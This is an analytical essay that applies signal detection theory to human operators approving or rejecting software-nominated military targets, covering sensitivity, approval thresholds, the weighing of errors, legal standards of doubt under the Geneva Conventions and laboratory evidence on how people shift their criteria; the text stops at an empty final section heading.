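# Signal detection analysis of human approval of machine-nominated targets as request rates rise

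## Approving machine-nominated targets as a detection task

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions people make on imperfect evidence. It grew out of work in the early 1950s on radio receivers and on human observers looking for faint signals, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, eyewitness identification and the testing of machine classifiers. Unlike a plain score of right and wrong answers, the theory separates how well a person can tell two states of the world apart from how much evidence the person requires before choosing one answer over the other.

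Armed forces put people in this position when they use software to nominate targets. A nomination is an object or person that the software puts forward for a human operator to approve or reject. It is valid if the rules in force permit an attack on it and the software has labelled it correctly, and invalid otherwise. The operator has to tell which, and may have little time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that the machines may outpace the people who must authenticate their targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

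When requests arrive faster, operators might lose the ability to tell valid nominations from invalid ones, or they might keep that ability but approve on weaker evidence. Either change would let more invalid targets through, but the two have different causes and probably different remedies, so it is important to measure them separately.

### A single approval

One current system is the US military's Maven Smart System. It combines many data feeds, including the output of automatic target recognition, and gives users a graphical interface, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A nomination in such a system would typically consist of a position, a label, and the imagery or signals the label is based on, perhaps with a confidence score.

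How much the operator can check depends on the sensor, the time, and what other information is available. In *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, Turner (1995) described how a strike aircraft's crew receives target coordinates from a surveillance aircraft. The target can move and the coordinates may be old or inexact, so the crew must confirm the target's location and identity with an infrared or optical sensor. One such sensor had a field of view just 1.67 degrees wide, which aircrews likened to "looking through a soda straw". An operator at a desk may have more information, such as earlier footage or a map of protected sites. Even so, a clear picture of a truck may show its type but not who is inside or what they are doing.

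Approval can lead directly to an attack. The defence publisher Janes, drawing on conversations in May 2026 with Palantir, the company behind Maven's software, reported that parts of the process can run automatically up to the point where a human approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Elsewhere, a lawyer or commander may review the target after the operator. A rejected nomination is removed from the queue or sent back for more observation.

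Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Nomination is valid** | Hit | Wrong rejection |
| **Nomination is invalid** | False approval | Correct rejection |

A hit here is a correct decision to approve, whether or not a weapon later strikes anything. Detection theorists call a false approval a "false alarm" and a wrong rejection a "miss". Two rates, H and F, describe all four cells. The operator approves a share H of valid nominations and a share F of invalid ones, and rejects the remaining 1 − H and 1 − F.

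F often has no denominator in open-ended search, because nobody can count how many times a pilot scanning moving terrain correctly reported no target. Turner noted that evaluators of automatic recognisers had for this reason plotted hit rates against a count of false alarms instead of a rate. Machine nominations make the denominator countable, because the operator approves or rejects each one separately. But H then covers only nominated targets, and a real target that the software never nominated appears in none of the four cells.

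### Sensitivity, criterion and the ROC curve

The theory treats the result of an inspection as a single number, x, which represents the strength of the operator's impression that the nomination is valid. Valid nominations tend to produce higher values of x than invalid ones, but the two ranges overlap.

Radar images from a US Air Force experiment suggest where the overlap comes from. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), observers looked for a Scud missile launcher in scenes that also held a German truck, which the organisers of the original flight trials had put there to cause confusion. The truck resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. At a resolution of roughly 4 feet, the 43-foot launcher spans at most eleven resolution cells and the truck about seven. A poor image of the launcher may well look less like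 a launcher than a good image of the truck.

In the simplest version of the theory, x follows one normal distribution (a bell curve) for valid nominations and another for invalid ones, and both have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The distance between the two means is the sensitivity, d′. The operator approves whenever x exceeds some cut-off, and the criterion, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two means. If the midpoint is zero, valid nominations centre on d′/2 and invalid ones on −d′/2. H and F are then the areas of the two curves that lie beyond the cut-off:

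H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below y. Its inverse, z, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Solving the two equations for the two unknowns gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d′ of zero means that the curves coincide and the operator cannot discriminate. A c of zero puts the cut-off midway between the curves. The operator is more ready to approve when c is negative and more reluctant when it is positive.

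The likelihood-ratio threshold, β, is another way to express the cut-off. It is the height of the "valid" curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the "invalid" curve there. The operator approves a nomination only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under "valid" as under "invalid". With two bell curves of equal width, β = exp(d′ × c), so c = 0 corresponds to β = 1. The best β depends on the mix of valid and invalid nominations and on how serious each kind of error is.

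An operator who keeps the same d′ but moves the cut-off trades one error for the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate H against the false-approval rate F for every possible cut-off at one sensitivity. It runs from the corner where the operator rejects everything to the corner where they approve everything. Greater sensitivity bows the curve further towards the corner with all hits and no false approvals, and zero sensitivity flattens it to the diagonal, where H equals F.

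Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with two imaginary people in a test of memory for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2.0, so their memories are about equally good, even though the first person is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, averaged over old and new faces. They are on the same ROC curve, but c is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second.

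### An example with 100 nominations

Suppose that 90 of 100 nominations are valid, so the prior validity, π, is 0.90. An operator with H = 0.95 and F = 0.30 approves, on average, 85.5 of the 90 valid nominations and 3 of the 10 invalid ones, for a total of 88.5. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is about 2.17 and c is about −0.56. β is about 0.30, so this operator approves even when the evidence is up to about three times more likely for an invalid nomination than for a valid one.

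Suppose a second operator ignores the evidence and approves 88.5% of nominations at random. H and F are then both 0.885, and d′ is 0. This operator also approves 88.5 nominations, but about 9 of them are invalid instead of 3. A third operator with perfect discrimination might approve the same number and let through no invalid ones. An approval rate of 88.5% is therefore compatible with any level of discrimination from none to perfect, so it can't show on its own whether the human check is working.

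Overall accuracy is not much better as a guide. The first operator decides 92.5 cases out of 100 correctly, while approving every nomination unread would give 90. The gap is only 2.5 points because most nominations are valid, even though the operator stops seven invalid targets in ten and unread approval stops none.

The table shows what the first operator would do with the same d′ of 2.17 and other criteria.

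| c | β | H | F | Approved | False approvals | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 93.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| −0.56 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 88.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 78.9 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| +0.56 | 3.4 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 63.5 | 0.5 | 27.0 |

Going from the second row to the last removes 2.5 false approvals but adds 22.5 wrong rejections. Only an increase in d′ would reduce both kinds of error at once.

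Calculating any of this requires cases where the nominated target is valid and cases where it is not. Wixted gives the example of a memory test that contains only faces the person has seen before. Someone who says "yes" to every face scores 100%, whether they have a perfect memory or none. A review limited to strikes on confirmed enemy positions would have the same defect, since it could yield H but not F.

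Estimates of d′ that rest on only ten invalid nominations are also rough. If the operator approves none of the ten, F is 0 and d′ becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to correct the rate slightly. Wixted replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases, while *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing people who work with AI, adds one half to each count and one to each total. Both corrections give the operator a d′ of about 3.3. A single false approval among the ten would give an uncorrected d′ of 2.9.

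### Valid target or machine error as the signal

Here the valid target is the "signal", and approving it is a hit. Much of the recent literature on human oversight of AI instead treats the machine's error as the signal. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argued that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting a system's errors, and proposed signal detection theory as a way to study what affects this. In their scheme, sensitivity is how well people detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence of one that they perceive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts corrected errors as hits, and *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory to error detection by people who confirm or disconfirm a machine's decision.

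Under the error convention, a hit is the rejection of an invalid nomination, so the hit rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H. The operator in the example would have a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The same formulas still give a d′ of 2.17, but c changes from −0.56 to +0.56 and β changes from 0.30 to its reciprocal, 3.4, so an operator called "liberal" under one convention is called "conservative" under the other.

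A reader who misses the switch can take a finding for its opposite. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models audit recommendations, half of them flawed, and varied how detailed an account of supposed checking came with each one. The more elaborate accounts moved c in the negative direction. For approvals of targets that would mean a greater readiness to approve, but Chen and colleagues treat the flawed recommendation as the signal, and their negative c means a greater readiness to reject. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. (The overseers were all machines, so the direction of the effect is no guide to what a human operator would do.)

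By contrast, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the convention adopted here. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and counted accepting a true theme as a hit. Some participants worked unaided, while others received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion fell from a cautious baseline of 1.16, by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. Word puzzles are very different from targeting, but the result shows people accepting on less evidence without a significant change in accuracy, a shift that a check on accuracy alone would miss.

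### Assumptions of the model

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, with no particular reason to expect it. Valid nominations might be mostly vehicles of a few known types, while invalid ones are a mix of decoys, farm machinery, empty buildings and stale coordinates. If the invalid curve is 1.5 times as wide as the valid one, and their means are two standard deviations of the valid curve apart, an operator whose cut-off is at the mean of the valid curve has an apparent d′ of 1.33. Moving the cut-off down to the mean of the invalid curve raises it to 2.0, although the operator is no better at telling valid nominations from invalid ones. A change in readiness to approve would then look like a change in discrimination, even though the theory is meant to separate the two.

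Wixted notes that the two distributions often have unequal widths in real data, and recommends measures that allow for this, such as d_a and the area under the ROC curve. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen valid nomination makes a stronger impression than a randomly chosen invalid one, and is about 0.94 for the operator in the example. Both measures need several points on the curve, but a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates gives only one. Operators can provide the rest by reporting how confident they are instead of only approving or rejecting.

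The model also assumes that decisions are independent and come from one stable process, which may not hold for machine nominations. If software mistakes a type of civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, it may nominate a dozen of them in an afternoon, and an operator who wrongly approves the first will probably approve the others. Those twelve false approvals would be closer to one failed test than to twelve independent ones.

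Operators can also inspect some nominations and approve the rest by default, that is, without an inspection that could have led to rejection. Suppose the operator with H = 0.95 and F = 0.30 inspects only half of the nominations and approves the other half by default. H rises to 0.975 and F to 0.65, which gives a d′ of 1.58 and a c of −1.17. It looks as though both discrimination and caution have declined, even though the inspections that do take place are as good as ever. Without some record of which nominations the operator examined, it is hard to tell such a decline from skipped inspections.

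The operator's evidence includes the machine's advice as well as the object under inspection. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of trials. Their accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also gave a judgement before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first judgements did not decline significantly. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, but their experiment suggests that it is risky to pool a whole shift into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, since the quality of the machine's output can change during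 the shift without the operator knowing.

Another assumption is that every nomination is either valid or invalid. The status of some targets is a matter of degree or dispute, such as a building that fighters use on some days or a person whose part in the fighting is marginal. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, developed a version of the theory for such cases. In their main example, air traffic control, US rules define a conflict between two aircraft by a fixed minimum separation of 5 nautical miles horizontally, but a controller may treat 8 miles as urgent in complicated traffic and be unconcerned by 6 in level flight. They therefore give each event a value s between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is a signal (1 for a collision, 0.9 at 5 miles, 0.5 at 10), and each response a value r for the degree to which it is a "yes". An event can then be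 partly a hit and partly something else. Its degree of hit is the smaller of s and r. If r is larger than s, the response was too strong, and the difference is the degree of false alarm. If r is smaller than s, the difference is the degree of miss. The degree of correct rejection is 1 minus the larger of s and r. With s = 0.8 and r = 0.9, for instance, the degree of hit is 0.8, and the degrees of false alarm and correct rejection are each 0.1.

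The four values always add up to 1. The fuzzy hit rate is the sum of the hit values divided by the sum of the s values, and the fuzzy false-alarm rate is the sum of the false-alarm values divided by the sum of the 1 − s values. These two rates are used to calculate d′ in the usual way. If every s and r is 0 or 1, the calculation is the same as in ordinary detection theory.

Approval is all or nothing, so r is 1 or 0. Approving a target of degree s then counts as a hit to the extent s and as a false approval to the extent 1 − s. Suppose that 84 of the 100 nominations are now clearly valid, 4 are clearly invalid and 12 are contested, with s = 0.5. The operator performs as before on the clear cases and approves all 12 contested ones. The fuzzy rates are H = 0.95 and F = 0.72, and d′ drops from 2.17 to 1.1. If the analyst instead counts the contested targets as valid, d′ is 2.2, and if as invalid,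 it is 0.7. The operator looks competent or poor on the same 100 decisions depending on how the analyst classifies the contested targets, which has nothing to do with the operator's eyesight. Langer and colleagues met the same problem with unfairness, which nobody can detect as an error until someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

Parasuraman and colleagues point out that their fuzzy method penalises people who must answer yes or no to a graded signal, and that the penalty grows as s approaches 0.5. The fuzzy figure is therefore not a neutral compromise between the other two, since an operator who is given more contested cases will score worse than a colleague for that reason alone. They suggest collecting graded responses, such as confidence ratings, even where the action is binary. Failing that, an analyst can leave out the middle cases, or round s to 0 or 1 at a sensible cut-off and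 repeat the analysis with other cut-offs.

For targeting, rounding seems the better default. Many doubtful targets are either valid or invalid, and the operator just doesn't know which. A closed lorry carries either rockets or flour, and the operator's uncertainty about its load belongs in the evidence, x, rather than in the truth. Where status really is a matter of degree, the decision to attack is still yes or no, and rules that resolve doubt in favour of civilian status would put the contested cases among the invalid. Reporting d′ with those cases counted first as valid and then as invalid at least shows how much of the result depends on the law and how much on the operator.

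## Where the approval threshold should lie

An operator's sensitivity determines the ROC curve, but someone still has to choose a point on it by setting the approval threshold. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, stress that the best threshold depends on the goal, and that the best one for accuracy may be bad for reward.

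Maximizing accuracy would be a poor goal for targeting because it treats attacking the wrong person as exactly as bad as missing a chance to attack the right one. If 90% of nominations are valid and d′ is 2, the criterion that produces the most correct decisions is −1.10. At that criterion, the operator makes only about seven errors per 100 nominations, but approves 54% of invalid nominations along with 98% of valid ones.

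### Weighing one error against the other

Let K be how many times worse a false approval is than a wrong rejection. If K is 10, approving one invalid nomination is as bad as rejecting ten valid ones. K is lower when the target is a launcher about to fire, and higher when the operator can reject the nomination and look again in an hour, since a wrong rejection then does little harm.

Suppose that, after the inspection, the probability that the nomination is valid is p. Taking one wrong rejection as the unit of cost, approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × K and rejection an expected cost of p. Approval is the better choice when p > (1 − p) × K, which rearranges to

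p > K/(1 + K)

The operator therefore needs to be more than 75% sure if K is 3, and more than 98% sure if K is 50.

Bayes' rule connects p to the evidence. The odds of validity after the inspection, p/(1 − p), are the odds before it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the quantity that the operator compares with β. Substituting this into the rule shows that the operator should approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds

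β* = [(1 − π)/π] × K

Landy's handbook chapter, also called *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the same threshold from four payoffs, one for each outcome. Only two differences between the payoffs matter. K is the gain from rejecting an invalid nomination instead of approving it, divided by the gain from approving a valid one instead of rejecting it. O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* also gives the formula and illustrates the idea with a fighter pilot who sees an object in the distance. Whether the pilot reports a hostile aircraft depends on both the view and the pilot's willingness to risk a false alarm.

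The derivation so far works for evidence of any distribution. With two bell curves of equal width, β is exp(d′ × c), so the best criterion is

c* = ln β*/d′

(Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the "invalid" curve instead of the midpoint, which adds d′/2 to the figure.)

The formula can also be used to infer K from an operator's criterion. The operator in the earlier example, with β = 0.30 and π = 0.90, behaves as if one false approval were about 2.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. To justify the strictest criterion in that example, β = 3.4, K would have to be about 30. An analyst who knows an operator's hit and false-approval rates can therefore ask a commander whether the implied K is the intended one.

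The threshold on the evidence depends on π as well as K. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the same point about scientists, who can't adjust their standards of proof to the stakes without considering base rates. If K is 5 and 90% of nominations are valid, β* is 0.56 and the operator should lean towards approval. If the share of valid nominations drops to 80%, β* is 1.25 and the operator should lean towards rejection, although the stakes are the same. The share depends on the software's own filter, and an operator may not notice that it has changed, just as most of the clinicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment did not notice their AI getting worse.

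### The best threshold as sensitivity falls

The table shows the best policy for 100 nominations, 90 of them valid, at two values of K and three levels of sensitivity. The last column is the expected loss, again in units of one wrong rejection.

| K | d′ | c* | H | F | False approvals | Wrong rejections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
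| 50 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 79.9 | 86.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 3.43 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.10 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.20 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 29.9 |

As d′ falls, c* moves away from zero, because the formula divides by d′. The direction depends on whether K is larger or smaller than the odds of validity, which are 9 to 1 here. The operator ends up rejecting almost everything when K is 50 and approving almost everything when K is 3. In both cases the evidence is rarely strong enough to change the decision the operator would make without looking. The best criterion stays at zero for every d′ only when K is exactly 9.

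Rejecting all 100 nominations unread would produce a loss of 90 whether K is 3 or 50. Approving them all would produce a loss of 30 if K is 3 and 500 if K is 50. If K is 3, an operator with a d′ of 0.5 would gain almost nothing by inspecting carefully instead of approving by default, since the loss would still be 29.9 with the best possible criterion. If K is 50, approving by default is far worse than rejecting everything. Whether approval by default is an error therefore depends on the stakes, and a critic who calls it one should be able to give a rough value for K.

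This does not excuse an operator whose d′ is low because they don't examine the nominations, or a commander who leaves them no time to do so. Even at K = 3, raising d′ from 0.5 to 2 would halve the expected loss. Lack of time is one likely reason for low sensitivity, and no choice of criterion makes up for it. With K at 50 and a d′ of 1, an operator using the best criterion rejects 89% of the valid targets, so the armed force gets little from its software.

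### The objection to pricing lives

K is an exchange rate between the lives of people attacked by mistake and the military value of the targets that an operator lets go. Many people think no such rate exists. Diplomats raised a similar objection in the 1970s while drafting Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) recount in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that some delegates opposed this rule because it compares values that have no common measure. These delegates feared that an attacker could always claim enough advantage to override the protection of civilians.

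Schmitt and Schauss, both military lawyers, nevertheless set out their own view as an inequality. An attack on an uncertain target is justified if the value of the desired effect times its probability exceeds the value of the unintended harm times its probability. Both probabilities include the chance that the weapon kills whoever it is aimed at. For people this chance is usually the same whether the target is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. What remains is

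p × military value > (1 − p) × harm

which is the earlier rule, with K equal to the harm divided by the military value. (The military value already allows for the chance that killing the target will not have the effect the attacker wants.) On this view there is no single threshold. A commander whose death would disrupt the enemy's operations may be a lawful target at a level of doubt that would protect a low-level fighter. Schmitt and Schauss insist that nobody should feed numbers into their formula, since the value of an attack has no mathematical expression. But if commanders do have a sense of how important a target is, as they also say, then they have a rough K.

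The legal scholar Adil Haque accepts that the certainty required should vary with the stakes, but he thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person by mistake than to spare, by mistake, someone who may go on to kill an innocent person. In his example, a soldier sees three armed men who may be insurgents. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before attacking. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, being "reasonably confident" is enough, and if they seem about to attack many more, a "reasonable belief" is enough. On this view, K is above 1 even when equal numbers of lives are at risk on both sides. Haque also treats reasonable belief as a minimum that no military value can override. K can't represent that minimum, so it has to be a separate limit on p.

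The law doesn't require certainty before an attack, and Schmitt and Schauss point to long-standing state practice of attacking despite some doubt. A stricter view, that no military gain ever offsets the mistaken killing of a civilian, would make K infinite. The operator would then have to reject every nomination, because in practice none is certain.

### A cap on false approvals

Engineers can set a threshold without assigning values to errors by using the Neyman–Pearson rule, which needs neither π nor K. Someone fixes the highest tolerable false-approval rate, α, and the operator then approves as many valid nominations as possible without exceeding it. TU Berlin's *Neyman-Pearson and the ROC* presents this as the method for problems like radar, where the prior probability of a target is rarely known or is disputed.

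The best rule under a cap on false alarms is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Neyman-Pearson Detectors* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proves this by comparing the threshold rule with any other rule that has the same false-alarm rate. Where the two rules disagree, the evidence accepted by the threshold rule has a higher likelihood ratio than the evidence accepted by the other. These cases add equally to both rules' false-alarm rates, so the threshold rule gets more hits.

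For two bell curves of equal width, the hit rate is H = Φ(d′ + z(α)). With the cap α at 5%, H is 0.64 when sensitivity d′ is 2, 0.26 when it is 1 and 0.13 when it is 0.5. The cap never leads the operator to approve nearly everything. When sensitivity falls, the attacker misses more valid targets, but the share of invalid nominations approved stays the same. This is a strong argument for a cap if one thinks civilians should not be harmed because an operator is overworked.

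Capping the share of invalid nominations that are approved still leaves a trade-off. At a d′ of 2, if 90 of every 100 nominations are valid, lowering the cap from 5% to 1% prevents 0.4 false approvals per 100 nominations and gives up 24 valid targets. Whoever chooses the cap has to decide whether that is worth it. At the same sensitivity, a 5% cap also implies a K of about 33 when 90% of nominations are valid, but under 4 when half of them are. It is hard to see why a false approval should matter less when invalid nominations are common.

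Even if the false-approval rate is capped, the number of false approvals also grows with the number of nominations. With F at 5%, 100 nominations a day produce one false approval every two days, while 1,000 a day produce five daily. Keeping to one every two days at the higher volume would require an F of 0.5%. Even an operator whose d′ stayed at 2 would then approve only 28% of valid nominations, down from 64%. A higher request rate can therefore call for a stricter criterion even when sensitivity has not fallen.

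### Legal standards as thresholds

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I provides that, in case of doubt, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Both rules concern what the attacker knows about the particular target, so they seem to set a threshold on p rather than a cap on F.

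Schmitt and Schauss report that the treaty's drafters did not settle how much doubt triggers the presumption. The drafters also rejected an amendment from Belgium and the United Kingdom that would have ended the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. Under Britain's military manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

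States still disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), Radončić and Stanley-Ryan describe one state that protects people until its forces are sure they are not civilians, and another that weighs any remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The second approach is close to the rule with K. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, used to reject the presumption of civilian status as a rule of customary law, but its latest manual requires commanders to start from it.

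The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance ties the standard to the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do. Under the expected-value rule, urgency and harm also affect the required level, K/(1 + K), through K, but the quality of the intelligence does not. Poor evidence makes p harder to raise without changing that level. If a long queue of nominations counted among the circumstances, the legal standard would relax as the operator's sensitivity fell.

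Two phrases used in US policy sound more like numerical thresholds. Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan defined "positive identification" as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". In 2013 the Obama administration required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both about the target and about the absence of harm to non-combatants. The requirement about non-combatants goes beyond the decision analysed here, because a valid target can fail it if a family lives next door. PBS reported that the White House did not apply the standard to its bombing of Iraq and Syria, and according to Brookings, the Trump administration replaced it in 2017 with "reasonable certainty" about civilian casualties.

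The next table treats such phrases as minimum values of p. The percentages are only illustrations, and π is again 0.90.

| Required p | Equivalent K | H at d′ = 2 | F at d′ = 2 | H at d′ = 1 | F at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.03 | <0.01 |

If "reasonable certainty" means 80%, a nomination from software that is right 90% of the time meets the standard before anyone has looked at it, so a purely probabilistic reading would permit approval by default. A standard of certainty alone guarantees inspection only if it is stricter than π (here, 90%). Article 57 separately requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives.

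Requiring a minimum certainty for approval does not cap F, the share of invalid nominations that are approved. When an operator's d′ drops from 2 to 1 and the operator adjusts perfectly, a required certainty of 95% leads to far fewer approvals of valid nominations but slightly more of invalid ones. At 80%, F more than doubles. A government that wants to limit mistaken attacks under heavy load would need to cap F as well.

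Lawyers dispute how far "near certainty" differs from what the law already requires. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy* calls it almost impossibly high and says it exceeds the legal standard of reasonableness. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* argues in effect that, away from active war zones, the law of war may itself approach that level. If the required certainty depends on K, both could be right about different strikes, because waiting usually does less harm where there is no battle.

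It is also hard to tell from casualty figures how a standard changed the threshold. *Double Standards* (2021) examined US drone strikes in Pakistan and found a sharp break in civilian casualties about two years before the near-certainty policy was announced, which matched the accounts of officials who had carried out the policy. A stricter criterion could produce such a change, but so could longer surveillance, which would raise d′. Separating the two would require knowing how many valid targets the operators let go.

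The US military set numerical "non-combatant casualty cut-off values" for strikes in Iraq and Syria, and removed them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. These values concerned expected harm to civilians in a strike, not doubt about the target, but they suggest that an armed force can state its stakes in numbers.

### How far people move their criterion

Stating K is not enough if operators don't act on it. In laboratory tasks, people usually shift their criterion in the right direction when the payoffs or frequencies change, but not far enough. Landy notes that researchers call this "conservatism", which is confusing because elsewhere in the theory a "conservative" criterion is one that demands strong evidence, while here the word can also describe someone who fails to become liberal enough.

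Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two squares, shown for 0.3 seconds, contained more dots. One held 100 dots and the other 85. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points for one side and one point for the other. The best criterion for the participants' sensitivity was 0.67 to 0.74 from neutral, but the median participant moved theirs by only 0.19 to 0.30. On other trials, participants learned that one side was three times as likely to be correct. They then moved their criterion by 0.55 to 0.75, compared with an optimum of 0.76 to 0.95.

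The shortfall with frequencies is less certain than it looks, because the favoured side was correct on only 66% of trials, about twice as often as the other. Measured against these true frequencies, people moved about far enough or a little too far. But they received no feedback that would have revealed those frequencies, so the stated odds are the fairer benchmark. This discrepancy does not affect the finding that people responded weakly to payoffs.

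If operators behave in the same way, they will respond more to the high share of valid nominations than to the gravity of a mistake. With π = 0.90, K = 50 and d′ = 2, the frequency of valid nominations lowers the best criterion by 1.10 and the stakes raise it by 1.96, which puts it at +0.86. An operator who made three quarters of the adjustment for frequency and a third of the adjustment for stakes, roughly as Zheng and colleagues' participants did, would end up at −0.17. F would be 0.20 instead of 0.03, and the expected loss would be about 113 per 100 nominations, which is worse than rejecting all of them unread. This extrapolates from points for counting dots to human lives, and Landy cites evidence that the effects of frequencies and payoffs don't simply add up as the theory predicts. Still, it shows how an operator could adjust to both factors in the right direction and err towards approval,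 even before any further shift that rare errors may cause.

Personal threat might also move the criterion, but the evidence is mixed. *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier shoot/don't-shoot experiments in which people under threat of electric shock correctly identified more enemies but also mistook more friends for enemies. The paper's own test of 79 US soldiers did not reproduce this. Figures in friendly or enemy camouflage walked towards the soldiers in a virtual environment, and either kind of error brought a shock in one session and a vibration in the other. The threat of shock affected the soldiers' decision times and confidence, but not their sensitivity or bias. It also did not change the emotions they reported, so it may not have simulated the stress of combat well.

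People fall furthest short of the best criterion when their sensitivity is close to zero and the best policy is to give the same answer every time. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested this with a simulated security patrol. Students studied 70 computer-generated "suspicious" people and then had to pick them out from very similar "innocent" ones. They could barely tell the two groups apart, with an average d′ of 0.13. In some blocks the instructions said that anyone they called suspicious would face aggressive pursuit and probable injury, and that it was very important not to accuse the innocent. The way to comply was to call everyone innocent, but without feedback the students still called 39% of the innocent people suspicious.

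Financial incentives worked no better than instructions. In a second experiment, each correct answer earned 10 cents, and in some blocks a false accusation cost 20 cents while a miss cost nothing. Half of the people were suspicious, so K and β* were both 3, and with a d′ of about 0.15 the best criterion was above 7. Without feedback, the students' average criterion was about 0.43. At their error rates, they earned roughly 2 cents a trial, but would have earned 5 by calling everyone innocent.

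Kantner and colleagues think people rely on the evidence in front of them even when they can tell it is almost worthless. They quote Green and Swets, two founders of the field, who suggested that participants find it hard to believe they are acting responsibly if they give answers they could have given with their backs turned. In a third experiment, each student did one of two patrols knowing they had not studied any suspicious people beforehand, but this reduced the critical errors only modestly. An operator who has two seconds per image and wants to act responsibly may likewise approve some targets and reject others based on impressions that carry almost no information.

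Feedback after every trial cut false accusations to about 25% in the first patrol experiment and to between 19% and 24% in the paid task. But in the patrol blocks where students were told to let nobody suspicious through, feedback made them less willing to flag anyone. Only 30% of the people in that experiment were suspicious, and the students had apparently learned that "innocent" was usually the correct answer. The effect reversed when the experimenters made suspicious and innocent people equally common. The students had been pursuing accuracy when their instructions set a different goal. Operators who approve real targets can do the same, and they seldom learn afterwards whether a nomination was valid.

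## How the machine's filter and the operator's own check combine

The engineers who build the targeting software partly determine π, the share of nominations that are valid. The software is a detector with its own sensitivity and threshold, and only objects that score above the threshold reach the operator. The software and the operator work in series, so an object is attacked only if it passes both.

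### Volume and validity

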